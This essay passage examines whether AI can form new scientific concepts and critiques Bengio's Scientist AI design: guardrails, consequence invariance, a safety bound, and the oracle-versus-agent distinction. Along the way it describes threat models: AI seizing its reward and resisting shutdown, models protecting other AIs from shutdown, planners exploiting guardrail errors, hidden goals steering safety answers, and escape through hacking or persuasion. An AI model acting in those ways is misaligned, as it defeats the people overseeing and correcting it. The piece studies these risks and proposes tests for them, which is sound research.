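Scientists in other fields can't check a new idea with Lean, so researchers often ask experts to judge it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 papers to rate hypotheses based on their own work, and 6,749 took part, or about one for every 18 papers. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

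Every model proposed far fewer null hypotheses (claims that an expected effect is absent) than people did. This matters for concept formation because scientists sometimes have to drop an old concept before they can form a better one, as when researchers had to stop treating bursts from a dish of neurons as noise. However, models that reason at length before answering proposed hypotheses as varied as those from human authors.

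Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, report less variety. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two scientific fields, the answers converged on similar ideas. The two findings may be compatible, since one model can give varied answers that still overlap heavily with those of other models. Bisht and colleagues point out that in the best-known successes of AI scientists, people specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what counted as success. They don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof checker finds errors in seconds. By contrast, a laboratory may need months to make a new material, and the result still needs interpretation.

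Neither study tests directly for new concepts, and neither does the most publicised biological claim of the autumn. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

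Even if Claude found the system unaided, it would have discovered an object that fits an existing category. The discovery might lead to a new concept once somebody works out what the enzymes do, but nobody had done so by early October.

### How could anyone measure concept creation?

Counting solved problems doesn't show whether AI systems have invented new concepts, because every solution could use old ones. So although METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded in August that mathematical discovery had sped up somewhat, the new results may not contain any new concepts. Automatic novelty scores don't help much either. Bao and colleagues found that widely used scores agreed only weakly with experts, and that language models acting as judges strongly favoured hypotheses written by language models.

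Asvin G. (2025), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, suggests looking at how a concept changes a search. He uses the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Someone who keeps trying arrangements learns almost nothing from each failure. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that it's impossible, and that if it were possible, each attempt would have a one-in-a-million chance of success. She would need about 2.9 million failures to become 95% sure. With the concept of colouring, she can prove it's impossible with a single count. Each domino covers one dark and one light square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

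On this view, a concept is good if it helps a reasoner learn more from each step of search across many problems. Researchers could test a definition from an AI proof by giving it to a system that hasn't seen the proof and measuring how much less search that system needs on unrelated problems. As a control, they would give a second system an equally long definition that the proof hardly uses. People wouldn't need to understand the definition first, so this test would avoid the main weakness of Benson-Tilsen's.

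Asvin G. seems to go too far in arguing that language models, unlike Euler, can't create a concept while they work on a single problem, because their concepts stay fixed as they reason. A model's weights stay fixed, but it can write down a definition and use it a thousand steps later, as DreamCoder did with its library. The test could help show whether any of the definitions in Claude's proof are as useful as Euler's.

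The hardest quality to measure is whether a concept opens up new questions. Asvin G. thinks this matters more than how much a concept shortens descriptions, and gives the zeta function as an example. Gauss counted primes in tables and noticed how they thin out. Once Riemann described the primes through the zeta function, mathematicians could ask where its zeros lie, which would be very awkward to state in terms of counting. Claude helped answer that question 167 years later, using a concept Riemann had supplied.

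## Can a safe research assistant discover new concepts?

The AI systems that solved famous open problems in 2026 either planned their work or relied on people to plan it. We therefore can't tell from their results whether an assistant without goals of its own could make similar discoveries.

The discovery of prions shows what such an assistant would have to do. In the 1960s, researchers knew that injecting tissue from a sheep with scrapie, a fatal brain disease, made healthy sheep ill. Most suspected a virus, but the tissue stayed infectious even after radiation strong enough to destroy the genes of known viruses. The missing concept was the prion, a misfolded protein that makes healthy copies of the same protein misfold too. Prions multiply without genes, which hardly anyone had thought possible.

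### How Scientist AI would weigh a hypothesis

Scientist AI began with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues that training AI through rewards is dangerous. It compares such an AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish once it grows up. Similarly, a capable AI might learn that it could get more reward by controlling the computer that stores the reward and stopping people from switching the AI off.

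Imitating people may cause trouble too. Some AI models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said this behavior is hard to explain as a step towards some other goal, but that protecting others like yourself is very human.

Bengio and colleagues therefore want a system that explains human writing without imitating it. Their design has four steps:

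1. **Label the data.** Most text enters as a record that somebody made a claim, such as "a 1962 article stated that a virus causes scrapie". Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter as facts.
2. **Propose explanations.** A trained component called the explainer suggests statements that might account for a record. These must include the claim itself, "a virus causes scrapie". They might also include "the author assumed that everything infectious has genes".
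3. **Weigh them.** A neural network called the predictor gives each statement a probability. Its target is the answer that Bayes' rule would give from a fixed set of data.
4. **Decide what to release.** Separate code, called the scaffold, passes questions to the predictor and runs any tools. It also asks how much an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, this "guardrail" withholds the answer.

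With the labels, repeating a claim adds little to its probability. If a thousand articles copied one textbook, the copying explains why they all make the same claim, whether or not the textbook was right. This could help with discovery, because the system doesn't have to accept what most scientists believe.

Suppose the explainer generates the hypothesis that whatever causes scrapie has genes, and the predictor assigns this a probability of 70%. Radiation should make infected tissue harmless 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The predicted chance that radiation will work is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 69.5%. When the radiation fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of genes to 0.035/0.305, or about 11%. The predictor now assigns a low probability to a mistaken belief that most experts held, but it still has no explanation of how something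 without genes could multiply.

### Training that ignores consequences

Rewarding accurate forecasts can teach an AI to steer the events it forecasts. Suppose an AI forecasts a 10% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 10%. If it had forecast 99%, they would have panicked and the chance really would have been 99%. Both forecasts are correct, but the second leaves less uncertainty about the outcome, 0.08 bits instead of 0.47. An AI rewarded for how well its forecasts turned out would therefore do better by forecasting 99%, which would ruin the bank.

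Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. Training may reward the predictor for fitting past data, but never for what happens after it answers. Developers also must not choose between versions of the predictor by comparing their effects in use.

The predictor can still forecast consequences. For the bank, the scaffold looks for a forecast q such that

q = Q(bank fails | the system releases q)

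where Q is the predictor's probability. Here, 10% and 99% both qualify, and the scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as picking the safer one.

The formal definition involves swapping futures that are equally likely given the past, for example by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of those futures.

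In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and predicting a move makes it more likely. If the predictor has mirror symmetry, it must push the marker left at −3 as strongly as it pushes it right at 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from everywhere, which would take a push to the right at both places. It can still steer the marker to 0 by pushing left at 3 and right at −3, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also require symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric mistakes.

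### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor is "dangerous" if using it raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount, even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error. C is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

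They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. A predictor with a hidden goal would make all the errors for the same reason, so we learn little about how rare such predictors are by counting errors. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but it also doesn't provide a value for R.

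The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Accurate networks are the most important ones to study, but a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well, so researchers can't collect a large sample of accurate ones and count how many are dangerous.

The argument also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, but small risks could add up. If each answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1% and the effects multiply, 1,000 answers raise them about 21,000-fold. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that somebody builds from the predictor.

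### Where would the idea of a prion come from?

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents hypothesis generation as one of the system's main uses. In principle, the right hypothesis is available from the start, because the ideal prior covers every causal model that someone could write as a program. But as with Solomonoff's list, something has to find that hypothesis, and in Scientist AI the explainer does this.

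In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this component a generator. They allow it to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the neutral predictor evaluates whatever it proposes. They compare this to mathematics, where a trustworthy checker can verify a proof from an untrusted source.

The comparison works well once a hypothesis exists. If the explainer writes "a protein can multiply by making others misfold", the predictor can compare that with the radiation results. But like any passive eliminator, the predictor can't add a missing hypothesis. If the explainer generates only hypotheses about viruses and toxins, the system will never evaluate the prion hypothesis.

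New words cause a further difficulty. The predictor learns what "virus" means from records that use it, and Bengio and colleagues rely on this to keep its statements tied to reality. No record from the 1960s would contain "prion", but the explainer could define it with familiar terms such as "protein", "fold" and "copy". A new basic notion, as fractions are to a child first learning them, can't be defined this way. Bengio and colleagues want the system to be uncertain when a statement's meaning is poorly anchored, and to withhold answers when safety is at stake. That is sensible, but it would make the system least confident in the most original hypotheses.

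The predictor might also have concepts that it can't put into words, as AlphaZero seems to. Bengio and colleagues accept that such knowledge may never appear in the explainer's statements. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system might withhold what it knows but won't lie. That may be enough for safety, but a concept that the system never expresses doesn't help a scientist.

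### Who would choose the experiments?

Scientist AI has no drive to run experiments. In Fornasiere and colleagues' design, it averages the predictions of theories that fit all the past data equally well, and does not look for an experiment to decide between them.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a safe research assistant of this kind will fall behind AI systems that explore. It also argues that nobody can work out the correct causal model without taking actions or making causal assumptions. One reply is that good assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The critic answers that a system relying on such language would only index what people have already written.

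A system can learn from experiments that other people have published, though not from ones that nobody has run, so that answer goes too far. The radiation results were in print for many years before most researchers accepted prions, so a system that only read papers could have reached that conclusion before they did.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the scaffold, meaning the code built around the predictor, can gather information while the predictor stays free of goals. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio added that a good predictor can estimate how much information an experiment would provide. The scaffold could use these estimates to pick an experiment that is both informative and safe. If it only picks the best experiment from a list, it is a one-step query chooser.

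*AI Safety* (2026) gives the scaffold a larger role, in which it receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. The whole system then contains a planner outside the predictor. Moving the planner there is useful if people can read and audit it. For example, a program that ranks 50 experiments might be only a few lines long. But Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to consult an untrusted AI agent and check its proposals with the guardrail. Reading the scaffold's code would not reveal that agent's goals.

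### Could training the explainer produce a planner?

The explainer writes chains of statements, much as language models write out their reasoning. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which can make it easier to judge whether a conjecture is true. The first line of a sketch may be useful only as preparation for the tenth. If training favours whole chains that lead to better predictions, it will tend to favour an explainer that chooses the first line to prepare for the tenth, which would be internal planning.

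Consequence invariance rules out rewards for effects on the world, but it doesn't forbid planning how to find a better explanation of past data, which is what training is supposed to reward. So even if Scientist AI had come up with the concept of the prion, that wouldn't show that discovery is possible without planning.

Bengio and colleagues mainly need the predictor to stay honest. They argue that an explainer would have trouble misleading it, because the predictor assigns a probability to every step and training penalises chains whose steps don't support their conclusion. A planner with its own goal could also arise inside the predictor. They expect such a planner either to show up in the explanations or to make coordinated errors that training penalises. But they admit this problem is only partly solved, since a network might give coherent explanations in general while steering the answers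 that matter for safety.

### Is a predictor really different from an agent?

In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The commenter's example was an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality, which would become a chess player as soon as people called its outputs "moves". Another commenter wrote that if you act on a system's advice in any way, the system is an agent.

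A reply drew a better distinction, based on how a system selects its outputs. An agent selects them to cause an outcome, so if people start to respond differently, it has to change what it tells them. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, selects them for their truth. Suppose you ask which of two roads is shorter, having secretly decided to take the one that isn't named. An agent that knew this and wanted you on the short road would lie and name the long one. An oracle would name the short road whatever you planned to do.

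Acting on an oracle's true answers doesn't turn it into an agent, but a true answer can still be unsafe. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a case in which someone asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. The list might be accurate, and the predictor might have no preference about whether anyone followed it, but following it could still cause harm that only the guardrail or the person reading the list could prevent.

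Commercial demand is likely to make the distinction between a predictor and an agent even less clear. A short program can use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the one most likely to succeed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero intends to build an agent from the predictor along these lines, because companies want agents.

Searching for the best action also tends to find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a planner that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. Bengio proposes using one network for both planning and the guardrail, and training it so that the planning part doesn't exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain. He expects to extend the safety guarantees to this agent, but the published theorem doesn't cover it.

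Another commenter pointed out that less agentic training might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might produce more agency. Nobody in the discussion could say which effect would be larger, and the commenter thought only experiments might settle it.

### Four arrangements, one disease

Scientist AI is only one way to build a safer assistant. Imagine giving four arrangements everything that people knew about scrapie in the 1960s:

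| Arrangement | What it might contribute | What it would probably miss | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A predictor that people question | The evidence already counts against a virus | A mechanism that neither the people nor the explainer suggests | Misuse of true answers |
| A one-step experiment chooser | The next test that best separates the known theories | Evidence that takes long preparation to get | The most informative test may be dangerous |
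| Trial and selection in a closed formal domain | A simulated protein that passes on its shape | Anything the simulation leaves out | Results that exploit a faulty scoring test |
| An internal planner with no outside actions | A theory of how something could multiply without genes | Facts that nobody has measured | Influence through its answers |

The experiment chooser would miss a preparation step that was important in the real history of scrapie research. In the 1970s, the neurologist Stanley Prusiner switched from mice to hamsters, which fall ill much sooner. The switch gave him no information about what causes scrapie, but it made later tests faster and helped his group purify the infectious material. As with the astronomer's telescope, the benefits come only later, so a one-step chooser wouldn't make the switch unaided.

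Trial and selection depends heavily on the assumptions programmers build into the simulation. A blind search might find something like a prion if simulated proteins can change each other's shape and the score rewards matching the slow course of the disease, but it never will if the programmers assume that only genes can make copies. The same search has an advantage in mathematics, because a proof checker gives a reliable score without a model of the world.

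The internal planner has the best historical precedent. In 1967, the mathematician John Griffith suggested several ways a protein could multiply without genes of its own. He did no experiments for this, so thought alone could get close to the concept, though it couldn't establish which suggestion was right. In the 1980s, researchers found that healthy animals carry the gene for the protein, which reasoning about the older data could not have confirmed.

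Because these arrangements have different weaknesses, combining them looks better than picking one. An internal planner could propose mechanisms, a separately trained predictor could judge them, and people could decide which experiments to run. People would do the external planning, including tedious preparation such as changing animals. This would be slower than letting the AI run a laboratory, and it would work only if the planner could not plan around the people.

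### Would internal planning stay internal?

An internal planner needs at least one way to affect the world, or nobody would learn what it discovered. Its influence depends on the form of its answers. Choosing one of 1,000 experiments that people have already approved conveys about 10 bits, while a ten-page design conveys tens of thousands, enough to hide something harmful or persuade the reader of something false.

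*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests limiting what a system knows. A general AI without goals would write the training data for a narrow AI, leaving out subjects such as hacking and persuasion that could help the narrow AI escape. The narrow AI might still be far better than people in its own field. This approach is plausible for a mathematics assistant, though the paper warns that several narrow agents with complementary skills might work together. It is less reassuring in medicine, because knowledge of how a disease spreads could also be used to spread it.

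The planner's definition of success also matters. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to use tools only to reduce error on the current question. This limit is essential because a system that tried to reduce error on future questions would have the same reason to acquire computing power as an agent that seeks only knowledge. A planner with a fixed budget for one question has much less reason to acquire more.

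These limits reduce a planner's incentive and opportunity to plan externally, but it could still have the ability. If Gillen is right that research teaches a general skill of filling gaps, it probably would, and developers would then be relying on the limits to hold.

### Can people use a concept they don't understand?

People often benefit from discoveries before anyone understands them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. An AI might find that some combination of 40 blood measurements predicts who will fall ill, and a trial could confirm this even if nobody could explain it. But without an explanation, doctors wouldn't know when to expect the prediction to fail, and scientists would find it hard to build on.

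A concept that nobody understands is a greater safety problem when it leads to an action. If nobody understands a proposed treatment, people have to rely on the guardrail's estimate of its harm, which may come from the same predictor that supported the treatment. Requiring reasons in words, mathematics or code should help, but an explanation can be valid at each step and still be too long for anyone to read, as a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be.

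People can test a strange concept by asking for predictions that other theories don't make. If prions cause scrapie by making a normal protein misfold, animals without that protein should be immune. In 1993, researchers reported that mice without the gene for it didn't get the disease. Someone who found the idea of an infectious protein absurd could still have run that test and learned from it.

### Experiments that would test these designs

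Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their own safety argument. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by training error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, since the search might have missed some. Within each group, researchers could also check whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, indicate which predictors are dangerous. If they do, training might be multiplying the dangerous fraction.

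Other proposed tests check whether the labels work. The predictor should distinguish "X is true" from "someone said X", give consistent answers when a question is reworded or translated, and do so even in subjects where it has seen mostly claims. Bengio also plans to train small models from scratch and retrain existing strong ones with the new objective, to see whether they become more honest without losing ability.

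None of these tests measures whether the system can form new concepts. ARIA's invented worlds would be a good place to test this. Researchers could give all four arrangements the same computing power and the same number of experiments, in worlds where the simplest explanation requires a new term. They could vary how many preparatory steps are needed to get the key evidence. If the one-step chooser keeps up as that number grows, the case for planning gets weaker. They could also leave extra computing power within reach but forbid its use, and record which systems take it.

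The explainer needs its own test. Researchers could replace it with one that combines ideas at random, keep the same predictor, and measure how many fewer discoveries the system makes. They could also secretly remove the right hypothesis from the explainer's suggestions. A trustworthy predictor should then become less confident instead of settling on the best wrong answer.

Another experiment could test whether a system is an oracle or an agent. Researchers could ask the system which of two experiments would be more informative, and in half the trials tell it that the laboratory will run whichever one it ranks lower. An oracle should give the same ranking in all trials. If the system reverses its ranking when told that the lower-ranked one will be run, it is trying to get a particular experiment run.
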